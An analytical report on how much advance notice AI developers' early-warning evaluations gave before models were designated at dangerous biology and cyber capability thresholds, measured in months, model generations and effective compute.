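Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches that Critical Capability Level (CCL) if it can significantly assist people with few resources and so substantially increase their ability to cause a mass casualty event.

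Google ran a full set of tests because Deep Think differed exceptionally from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had tested before. Deep Think beat the best previous Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark Google reported, covering virology, laboratory skills and hazardous knowledge. Google treats such questions as precursor tasks. Experts also compared Deep Think's written answers with earlier models' answers to the same prompts, and often found them more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google withheld the threat models behind its tests, so outsiders can't check how far above the alert threshold the result was.

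Google did not decide whether Deep Think had reached the CCL, saying it needed to study the question in more detail. It took what it called a precautionary approach and released the model with additional safeguards. Its protection of the model's weights already met the level its framework recommends for this CCL.

Under the coding rules, the alert and the precautionary designation therefore fall on the same day. Google's staff must have known about the alert earlier, since they had time to add safeguards, but the public got no advance notice. A stricter analyst might leave the designation blank until Google says that a model has reached the critical capability level. That rule would also exclude Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had not determined whether that model had reached its threshold either.

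#### How independent the three cases are

All three biology designations came within about ten weeks of one another, between 22 May and 1 August 2025, but the evidence behind them overlapped. All three companies used virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and some form of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used the same benchmark of hazardous knowledge. If these tests overstate how much a model can help a novice, all three companies would have overestimated the danger at about the same time. The three designations are therefore best treated as somewhat less than three separate pieces of evidence.

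### Cyberattacks

#### Google DeepMind: an alert that stays on

In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind also reports that the model still met the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach. The company said it had put mitigations in place and was continuing to test more often.

The exact date of this alert is uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 9 May 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the later Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June. Google may well have disclosed the alert in one of these, but it did so no later than 1 August. The table uses 1 August, so any lead time measured from that date is a minimum.

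Google's results for Deep Think give an idea of how strong a model can be while remaining between an alert and a CCL.

| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attack tasks | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Deep Think solved nearly all of the easy and medium attack tasks but fewer than a quarter of the hard ones. Google concluded that the model had not reached either of the company's cyber CCLs, one for helping human attackers and one for attacking autonomously.

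ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived copy with commentary, records that in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. Google also reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro.

An alert becomes less informative as it stays on through a series of increasingly capable models. Outsiders can tell from it that the models are somewhere in the safety buffer, but not whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was much closer to the CCL than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could fix this by publishing an estimate of the remaining distance with each new model, or by adding a second alert threshold closer to the CCL.

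#### OpenAI: from Codex-Max to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's warning about High capability in cybersecurity came with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. The company rated the model below High but expected others to cross the threshold soon. The warning date of 19 November is provisional, so any calculation based on it is too.

The designation is better documented. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that in February the company deployed the first model it "treated as High capability in cybersecurity". "Treated as" is weaker than saying that the model had the capability, so the last column is marked "no".

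In this pair, as in the biology case from earlier in 2025, OpenAI announced that a threshold was near and later designated a different product from the one that had prompted the warning. The levels also matched, because OpenAI had moved to its two-level policy by November.

#### OpenAI: "cannot rule out" Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had previously assessed its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

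A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that the software's makers don't know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

The Astra warning came much sooner after the underlying tests than the 2025 warnings did. Anthropic and OpenAI had put their biology warnings of February 2025 in the documentation for finished products, whereas OpenAI wrote that the Astra results were from "the past few days" and that it had reached its conclusion the night before. That would date the conclusion to 6 August, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later gave the date as 7 August. The table also uses 7 August,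 because that is when the public found out.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports that it was the first OpenAI model at that level. The company had gathered several kinds of evidence in the meantime, which OpenAI describes in the same post:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training.
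- The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, that had become public only recently. Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.
- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. It did this when the browser opened a single file.
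- Astra also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

This evidence is much more direct than in any of the biology cases. The model carried out a large part of the dangerous task itself, so the testers didn't have to infer from written answers what it might help somebody do. Such evidence is easier to get in cybersecurity because a developer can run a real attack on a test computer, while nobody can do the equivalent with a biological weapon. The published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" systems, so deciding whether the model meets it still takes some judgment.

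The August statement could also be coded as a precautionary designation, made on 7 August and confirmed on 1 September. "Cannot rule out" is the standard reason for such a designation, and OpenAI responded by tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The table codes the statement as a warning because OpenAI had neither placed the model at Critical nor released it, and because the company later called its finding an "earlier assessment that Astra might reach" the level. If the statement is coded as a designation, this case has no public warning before the first designation, since the statement was the first sign that a particular model might be Critical.

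Treating August as a warning also has a drawback, because Astra may well have already had the dangerous ability when OpenAI made the statement. Tests between August and September added evidence about the model, while the company kept training it, with interruptions. The public record doesn't show how much Astra itself improved over those weeks.

### Warnings without a designation

The oldest row in the table dates from September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy. After testing Claude 2, the company said that its next generation of models could qualify for ASL-3. That generation was the Claude 3 family, and Anthropic released its early members under ASL-2. According to its Claude Opus 4 announcement, Anthropic had released every earlier model under ASL-2.

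The 2023 remark should not count as the warning for Opus 4, which arrived 20 months later. Anthropic had tied the remark to its next generation of models, so it lapsed under the coding rules. The remark was also cautious. A company that says its next models "could" reach a threshold may think the chance is one in ten, so one case in which they didn't doesn't prove the company wrong. The later warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was stronger, because "substantial probability" implies at least a serious possibility.

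Signs of growing ability in AI research have not led to a designation in the cases above. In February 2025 OpenAI took deep research's coding results as a sign of greater potential for self-improvement, but rated the model Medium because it did poorly on tests of real research. It later rated o3 and o4-mini below High for self-improvement. Google found that Deep Think had not reached either of its CCLs for machine learning research, and Anthropic determined in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed its higher threshold for automating AI research. These results are too general to add a row to the table.

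### New models in autumn 2026

The newest models add some possible cases but no complete ones. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google restricted early access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Google last updated the model card on 13 October.

According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's newsletter review of the model's 14-page card and 217-page safety report, Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". That could amount to one or more precautionary designations, but a row in the table needs a named threshold, and the summary might refer only to Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than CCLs. If one of the thresholds is the cyber CCL, Argon would supply the designation missing from the Gemini 2.5 Pro row, which stays open until that is confirmed.

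Google followed Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, again offering it first to a limited group of cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives results from external evaluations, which Google says were run without guardrails. Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of determining whether attackers could exploit them. Neither the scores nor the restricted launch counts as a warning under the rules, because they don't show where Carbon stands relative to a threshold.

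As it did with earlier models, Anthropic treats its autumn models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It says that none of them reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, without the experts and human participants it uses for its strongest models. A designation of this kind was an exceptional precaution when Anthropic applied it to one large model in May 2025, but it has since become routine even for a small model.

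Opus 5.5 comes closest to a new warning. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons, and gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards that also limit some legitimate biology research. Anthropic probably thinks the CB-2 threshold is getting closer, since it added these restrictions before a model reached it. But in February 2025 Anthropic had said that its next model might reach ASL-3, and it did not say the same about CB-2, so the table has no warning for CB-2.

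## Measuring the lead in months and in model generations

Five of the seven warnings have both a warning date and a designation date. Subtracting the first from the second gives the calendar lead. The table shows the days added up month by month.

| Case | Warning | Designation | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | 24 Feb 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 4 + 31 + 30 + 22 | 87 days (2.9 months) |
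| OpenAI, biology | 25 Feb 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 3 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 17 | 142 days (4.7 months) |
| Google DeepMind, biology | 1 Aug 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 | Same day | 0 days |
| OpenAI, cyber High | 19 Nov 2025 | 5 Feb 2026 | 11 + 31 + 31 + 5 | 78 days (2.6 months) |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | 7 Aug 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 24 + 1 | 25 days (0.8 months) |

The median lead is 78 days, but five cases are too few to generalise from, and three of them come from one company. Google DeepMind's cyber alert had been on for at least 202 days when the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro without a designation, so that case could end up with a longer lead than any in the table.

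Some of the dates are uncertain by a day or two. The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) is dated 19 November on OpenAI's main website and 18 November on its safety site, so the lead for cyber High could also be 79 days. The lead for Critical is 26 days if it starts on the night OpenAI reached its conclusion, and 27 if it runs from the public warning to the model's release on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

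### Starting from a different warning

Choosing a different statement as the warning changes the lead much more. OpenAI's biology lead falls from 142 days to 29 if the count starts from the company's second warning, on 18 June 2025.

Anthropic's lead can grow just as much. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the company's first policy to 19 September 2023. An analyst could measure the lead from Anthropic's remark that month about its next generation of models. Counting from 19 September to the launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 gives 611 days. The lead for the same designation is then about 20 months instead of 87 days, or seven times as long.

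The coding rules exclude the 2023 remark, which would also have been a poor guide to action. When Anthropic announced the policy, it placed current models, including Claude, at ASL-2. A security team that believed the remark would have hurried to prepare stricter safeguards for Claude 3, which launched without them.

The lead time for OpenAI's Critical designation could instead be counted from 5 February 2026, when the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. That gives 208 days, about eight times the 25 days from "cannot rule out". There is a case for the earlier start because High is the level just below Critical, and a careful security team could have begun preparing for Critical as soon as a model reached High.

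But the 208 days are better understood as the time between two designations than as notice of the later one. The February designation was not a forecast about Critical, and in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI was unsure that the model had even reached High. If a High designation were a warning about Critical, OpenAI's July 2025 High designation in biology would have been a warning about Critical biology, but the company's first Critical designation, 411 days later, was for cybersecurity.

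### Why the leads follow release schedules

In four of the five cases in the table, the warning appeared in documentation for a new model and the designation came with a launch. Astra is the exception. When a company issues both its warning and its designation at launches, the lead is the time between those launches, so it depends on engineering problems, computing power and competition as well as on how early the tests can detect a dangerous ability.

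Anthropic's 87-day lead is the time between the launches of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. If a chip shortage had delayed Opus 4 by 30 days, the lead would have been 117 days, even with the same tests and results.

OpenAI's lead times for the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity each spanned more than one launch. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini between deep research and ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5.2-Codex between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. Its warnings of February and November 2025 were worded almost identically, saying that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", which turned out to mean 142 days for biology and 78 for cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card* repeats the cybersecurity forecast word for word, so anyone who first read it there had less than 78 days' notice. The phrase seems to mean little more than "within the next few launches".

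Developers publish these warnings at launch, so their staff know the results before the public does. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development, from an early version with minimal fine-tuning to the final model. It ran the trials with human participants on one of the earlier snapshots, so it had some of the evidence for its warning before 24 February. OpenAI also tested deep research throughout training, and subscribers to its Pro plan could use the product before the wider release.

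Suppose Anthropic's managers had seen the worrying results 20 days before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They would have had 107 days until the launch of Opus 4, while everyone else had 87. Outsiders could have had those 20 days too if Anthropic had published the results when it got them.

OpenAI published its Astra warning almost at once, but the lead time was the shortest apart from Google's, which was zero, because Astra was already close to launch. Faster publication can't add much lead time when the first worrying test result comes that late.

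The Astra case also shows that a warning can lengthen its own lead time. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, so the 27 days from warning to release include some of that delay. Such a delay is a good use of a warning, but it doesn't show that the test gave early notice. To judge the test, we would need the release date OpenAI had planned before it saw the August results, which the company has not given.

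### What a month of notice is worth

Even if models were released on a fixed schedule, the value of three months' notice would vary, because models improve faster in some periods than in others. METR tracks the pace with its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's data from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, while AISI and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months in 2026.

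To convert a lead into doublings, one divides it by the doubling time:

doublings = lead in months ÷ doubling time in months

If time horizons double every seven months, a three-month lead is 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 of a doubling, and a model's time horizon would grow by about 35% during the lead (2^0.43 ≈ 1.35). If they double every four months, the lead is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 of a doubling, and the time horizon would grow by about 68% (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68).

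This matters for alert thresholds because developers set them at a distance in capability, not in time. Suppose horizons double every seven months and a developer sets its alert 0.43 of a doubling below the capability threshold to get three months of notice. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same alert gives only 0.43 × 4 = 1.7 months. To restore the three months, the developer has to set the alert 0.75 of a doubling below the threshold, which means more false alarms.

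The closed cases with a positive lead convert as follows, with a month taken as 30.44 days.

| Case | Lead | Doublings at seven months | Doublings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | 87 days | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI, biology | 142 days | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| OpenAI, cyber High | 78 days | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | 25 days | 0.12 | 0.21 |

An analyst should use the same doubling time for every case unless there is good evidence of when the pace changed. Applying the slow rate to OpenAI's biology case and the fast rate to its cyber High case would give leads of 0.67 and 0.64 doublings. The company's notice would then seem roughly constant, even though it fell by nearly half when measured in days.

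A security team can hire the same number of people and install the same amount of equipment in 87 days however fast models improve. But by the end of the lead, the team has to defend against a stronger model than the one that prompted the warning, so the same safeguards may no longer be enough. The developer also has less time to notice that its first plan was wrong.

In Google DeepMind's approach to safety, Shah and colleagues assume that general abilities won't jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they assume no limit on how fast abilities can grow over calendar time. If AI systems automated research, developers might have "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. A lead of three months could then cover several models' worth of progress.

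Time horizons are still only a rough guide to any particular threshold. According to the online review *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, METR measured that model's time horizon at 162 minutes, up from 137 for GPT-5, which is about 0.24 of a doubling. But between the same two models, OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

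Part of the difference is probably specific to the model. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Long hacking tasks benefit from that. Percentages also tend to rise quickly once a model can do the typical problem in a test. Even so, someone who judged OpenAI's progress towards the cyber threshold by time horizons alone would have thought it much slower than it was.

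### Three rules for counting generations

Counting models instead of months avoids picking a doubling time, but it requires a rule for what counts as a new generation. The simplest rule is to count changes of family name, such as from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Another is to count new runs of pretraining, the long first phase of training that produces the base model that later training refines. A third is to count every model released after the warning, up to and including the designated one.

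The table applies these rules to the two biology cases that have a positive lead.

| Rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | Deep research to ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| New family name | 1 | 0 |
| New pretraining run | Probably 1 | Probably 0 |
| Every release | 1 | At least 3 |

Anthropic's count is probably the same under every rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet belonged to the Claude 3 family, and Anthropic called it "our last model" when it explained the safeguards for Opus 4, so no model came between the two. The explanation doesn't cover how Opus 4 was trained, but Anthropic uses the name Opus for larger models than Sonnet, and a model of a different size normally needs its own pretraining run.

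OpenAI's lead in model generations ranges from zero to at least three, depending on what counts as a generation. Deep research ran on an early o3, and OpenAI places ChatGPT agent in the same family, so counting by family gives zero. Counting by release gives three (o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent), or more if specialised versions count, such as the o3 model for Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent.

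The pretraining count is the least certain, because OpenAI does not name the base model underneath deep research, and two models can belong to the same family without sharing a base. The count is still most likely zero. OpenAI attributes the reasoning abilities of this series to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that comes after pretraining, so it could have built all these models by further training one base in different ways. If ChatGPT agent had a new base model, the count would be one.

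Which company had more notice therefore depends on how the lead is counted. OpenAI's lead was 1.6 times as long as Anthropic's in days and at least three times as long in releases, but in family names OpenAI's lead was zero and Anthropic's was one.

The choice of rule also affects whether a forecast counts as correct. In the version OpenAI gave Axios, the June 2025 warning was about "successors" of o3, and the company designated ChatGPT agent 29 days later. The forecast was right if every release counts as a new generation, since ChatGPT agent was then a successor. If only a new family counts, ChatGPT agent was another version of o3, and the designation came a generation earlier than OpenAI had predicted.

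For the cyber cases, the number of generations depends on which warning is used as well as on the counting rule. Between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, there was no new family but there were at least three releases, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an "update" to its basic reasoning model, which may or may not have involved new pretraining. The August warning about Astra was zero generations ahead under every rule, because OpenAI warned about the same model it later designated. Counting from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra instead gives one new family, GPT-6, and at least three releases, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra itself.

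### How much can change within a generation

Capabilities can change even when the count of generations is zero. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI and found it about as good as o3 on tasks that needed little searching, but better on tasks that needed a lot. On ten very difficult biology questions that depended on finding the right publications, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the newer model, and ten questions is a small sample. Still, the agent seems to have gained a useful ability from better use of search, within the same family and probably on the same base model.

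OpenAI gave a similar reason for its precautionary designation. Each recent improvement could look minor on its own, but OpenAI believed that several together could push a model over the threshold. A rule that ignores changes within a model family would miss this kind of progress.

Counting every release has the opposite problem, because it gives small and large steps equal weight. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests OpenAI used to screen for High capability in cybersecurity. But it only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges, and on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications it scored 90% to GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. This step counts as one release, the same as any release that contributed to the much larger jump between August and November 2025.

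### Using the two measures

Months are the right unit for people who plan by the calendar, such as officials drafting rules or managers hiring guards and engineers. They work poorly for comparing the quality of two companies' tests, because the company that releases models less often will tend to look better. Comparing tests from different years has a similar problem if the pace of progress has changed.

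A count of releases is most useful for showing how many chances a developer had to check its warning. For example, testing o3 and o4-mini gave OpenAI another chance to assess how close the biology threshold was. The count is less useful for comparing developers with different release habits, because a company that releases many small variants will have more generations in the same number of days. Outsiders can count model family names most easily, but those names are partly marketing decisions.

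Lead time counted in pretraining runs matters most to the people who guard model weights. If a warning comes before the pretraining run for the dangerous model, they can prepare until that run produces something worth stealing. If the count is zero, the base model already exists and could be stolen when the warning comes. That was true of Astra in August 2026 and probably of OpenAI's biology case in February 2025. In the biology case, the teams building safeguards against misuse had 142 days before ChatGPT agent launched, but the security team may have had no lead time.

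## Measuring the lead in effective compute and capability scores

A lead measured in months depends partly on release schedules, and one measured in generations depends partly on how a company names its models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead used effective compute in their first early-warning systems, because a developer decides how much computing power to put into a training run and can stop to test after a set amount. The developer can therefore work out in advance how much notice a testing schedule should give.

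### What effective compute measures

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer calculations.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning. It planned to measure this from the model's results, such as its cross-entropy loss on a test set, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. This loss falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. A developer can fit such a curve to its older models and read off how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model's loss.

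Google DeepMind defined effective compute similarly in 2024, as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. It estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the common rule of thumb that compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, since a developer with six times the compute who scales both equally would make each √6 ≈ 2.4 times as large.

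Each company measures against its own older models, so a factor of four at Anthropic may not equal a factor of four at Google DeepMind.

### The 4x and 6x designs

In 2023, Anthropic worried mainly that a model could pass a capability threshold between tests, because serious tests take time and often require fine-tuning the model first. It committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It also aimed for a 6x safety buffer, so that a model should trigger the alert while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue during testing.

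Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute. It planned to design its early-warning evaluations so that it could be confident a model would pass them before coming within 6x of a Critical Capability Level.

Both companies added a rule based on the calendar, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without any more pretraining.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
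|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every 4x | Every 6x (an aim) |
| Safety buffer | 6x (an aim) | At least 6x |
| Rule for later improvements | Test every three months | Test for every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer of three months |

### How much notice the designs guarantee

The notice depends on where the tests happen to fall. If a test comes just as the model reaches the alert level, the developer gets the whole 6x buffer. The worst case is a test that comes slightly too early. The model narrowly fails to set off the alert, and the developer doesn't test again until effective compute has grown by another full interval. What remains is the buffer divided by the interval:

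worst-case notice = buffer ÷ interval

For Anthropic this was 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5x, so effective compute could grow by half before the model crossed the threshold. For Google DeepMind it was 6 ÷ 6 = 1x, so the model would cross the threshold just as the alert went off.

The typical case is the geometric mean of the best and worst cases, because effective compute grows by multiplication. This assumes that a test is equally likely to fall at any point in the interval on a logarithmic scale.

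| | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6x | √(6 × 1.5) = 3x | 1.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 6x | √(6 × 1) ≈ 2.4x | 1x |

The averages are fairly close, but only Anthropic's design guaranteed any notice. Google DeepMind could have matched that guarantee by testing at every 4x increase in effective compute or by raising its buffer to 9x. It treated its 6x buffer as a minimum, so the real buffer may have been larger. Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous levels might call for a test at every 2x increase, which would have doubled its guarantee to 3x.

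### Turning a buffer into a pass mark

These guarantees hold only if the alert goes off 6x below the threshold, so someone has to translate the buffer into a test score. Anthropic published a pass mark for only one set of tests, which measured whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. It listed five placeholder tasks, such as adding a feature to a web framework, and planned to replace them with tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks set off the alert. Anthropic called this a "conservative 50% threshold" that implemented the buffer.

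Counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts makes the test quite sensitive. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of passing a task, because 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52. But Anthropic didn't explain why passing half the tasks should put a model 6x below the danger level, and the size of that gap depends on how quickly scores rise with effective compute.

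Suppose a model at the real danger level would pass 90% of the tasks, 40 percentage points above the alert threshold. The size of the buffer then depends on how many points a model gains each time its effective compute doubles.

| Gain per doubling | Doublings between alert and danger | Actual buffer | Worst case with a test every 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40 ÷ 10 = 4.0 | 16x | 4x |
| 15 points | 40 ÷ 15 = 2.7 | 6.3x | 1.6x |
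| 25 points | 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 | 3.0x | 0.8x |

The 50% mark gives roughly the intended buffer if scores rise by 15 points per doubling. If they rise by 25 points, the worst case falls below 1x, so the model can cross the threshold before the test that should have warned of it. Finding the rate requires testing several models of known effective compute, and the rate may change for the next model.

If an alert had gone off more than 6x early, Anthropic planned to write new tests before resuming training. If a model had already passed the threshold during training, the company planned to lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised tests for biology and cyberattacks, but its policy gave no pass marks for them, so outsiders could not have checked the size of the buffer in these areas, where the public warnings later came.

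### From factors to months

To convert the remaining factor into time, one needs to know how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then after t months it has grown by g^(t/12). Setting this equal to the remaining factor f and solving for t gives:

t = 12 × ln(f) ÷ ln(g)

A reasonable starting assumption is that each year developers use five times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, so g = 5 × 3 = 15. With 1.5x remaining, t = 12 × 0.405 ÷ 2.708 ≈ 1.8 months.

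The table repeats the calculation for two other growth rates. The lower one comes from a worked example in the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, with 3x growth in compute and 3x in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic offers the example as an illustration, not an estimate.

| Remaining factor | g = 9 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (Anthropic, worst case) | 2.2 months | 1.8 months | 1.4 months |
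| 2.4x (Google DeepMind, average) | 4.9 months | 4.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 3x (Anthropic, average) | 6.0 months | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 6x (best case for both) | 9.8 months | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

Google DeepMind's worst case is zero months at any growth rate.

The growth rate, g, is uncertain. A company's compute can jump when a new data centre opens and then stay flat for months. Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on which models and tests researchers compare, and an industry average may not fit any particular developer. But the conversion isn't very sensitive to these errors, because it depends on the logarithm of g. Doubling g from 15 to 30 shortens every lead by only about a fifth.

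A real acceleration in research would matter more. In the same example, Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' growth in one, so 9x a year becomes 9 × 9 = 81x. This halves every lead in the g = 9 column, from 9.8 months to 4.9 for the full buffer and from 2.2 months to 1.1 for the worst case. A buffer that looks generous today could therefore become too small around when AI systems start to speed up AI research.

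The developer also needs some of the notice to run the tests. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide what to do within about a month of a model reaching the point that required a full assessment. Subtracting that month from the worst case at g = 15 leaves 0.8 months of notice.

#### Growth within a training run

The formula assumes that effective compute grows smoothly, as it roughly does across the industry over several years. Within one company, it grows in bursts, because each new model is trained from scratch and overtakes its predecessor partway through.

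Suppose a 90-day run uses the same amount of compute every day, its methods don't change, and the model crosses the threshold on the last day. The run has used 1/1.5 of its compute by day 60, so a warning with 1.5x remaining comes 30 days before the crossing, compared with 55 days on the smooth trend at g = 15. A warning with the full 6x remaining comes on day 15, which is 75 days before the crossing, compared with nearly eight months on the smooth trend.

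Even this example is too simple. Anthropic pointed out that a half-trained model may perform worse than its compute suggests, because performance may not rise in proportion to compute during training and because the model has not had all its fine-tuning. A developer testing on day 60 may therefore underestimate how capable its model effectively is.

The three-month rule helps less than it seems to, because a 90-day run may include no calendar test between the day the model reaches the alert level and the day it crosses the threshold. Only the compute-based tests could then give a warning. If growth were smooth at 15x a year, effective compute would grow by 15^0.25 ≈ 2x in three months, so the calendar tests would come well before the 4x or 6x tests. Both companies would then have the same worst case, about 6 ÷ 2 = 3x, or 4.9 months.

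#### Notice that stops running out

A lead in effective compute, unlike a lead in months, shrinks only while training continues. If a company pauses with 1.5x remaining, it still has 1.5x a year later. Anthropic's 2023 design depended on this because the company expected to train models that just passed the alert threshold and then pause until its safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind's first framework also allowed for pausing development.

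Converting the lead to months therefore matters most for a company that intends to keep training. Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Its 2026 policy commits it to delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead in developing highly capable models, though Anthropic says it may consider pausing in others.

### How the numbers disappeared

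Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in October 2024, a little over a year after announcing it. It explained in its log of policy changes that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the exact buffer a model needs. It kept the 4x testing interval but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because testing every three months had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

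Anthropic had to argue that each model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds, rather than use a fixed buffer. The argument included informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests. If "sufficiently far" meant only that the model would not cross a threshold before that round, the implied buffer was 4x. With a test every 4x, the worst-case lead was then 4 ÷ 4 = 1x, the same as in Google DeepMind's original design.

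If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than a 4x increase in effective compute until the stricter safeguards were in place. The 4x interval was still in the version of the policy that took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. By July 2026, Anthropic no longer had a testing interval based on effective compute. Instead, it published a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it released a significantly more capable model.

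Google DeepMind published its numbers in May 2024 and aimed to put the framework into practice by early 2025. On 4 February 2025, less than nine months after publication, it replaced the framework with a second version. In that version, it said that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly" but did not state the size of its safety buffer. Google DeepMind may therefore never have used the 6x design for a full cycle of tests.

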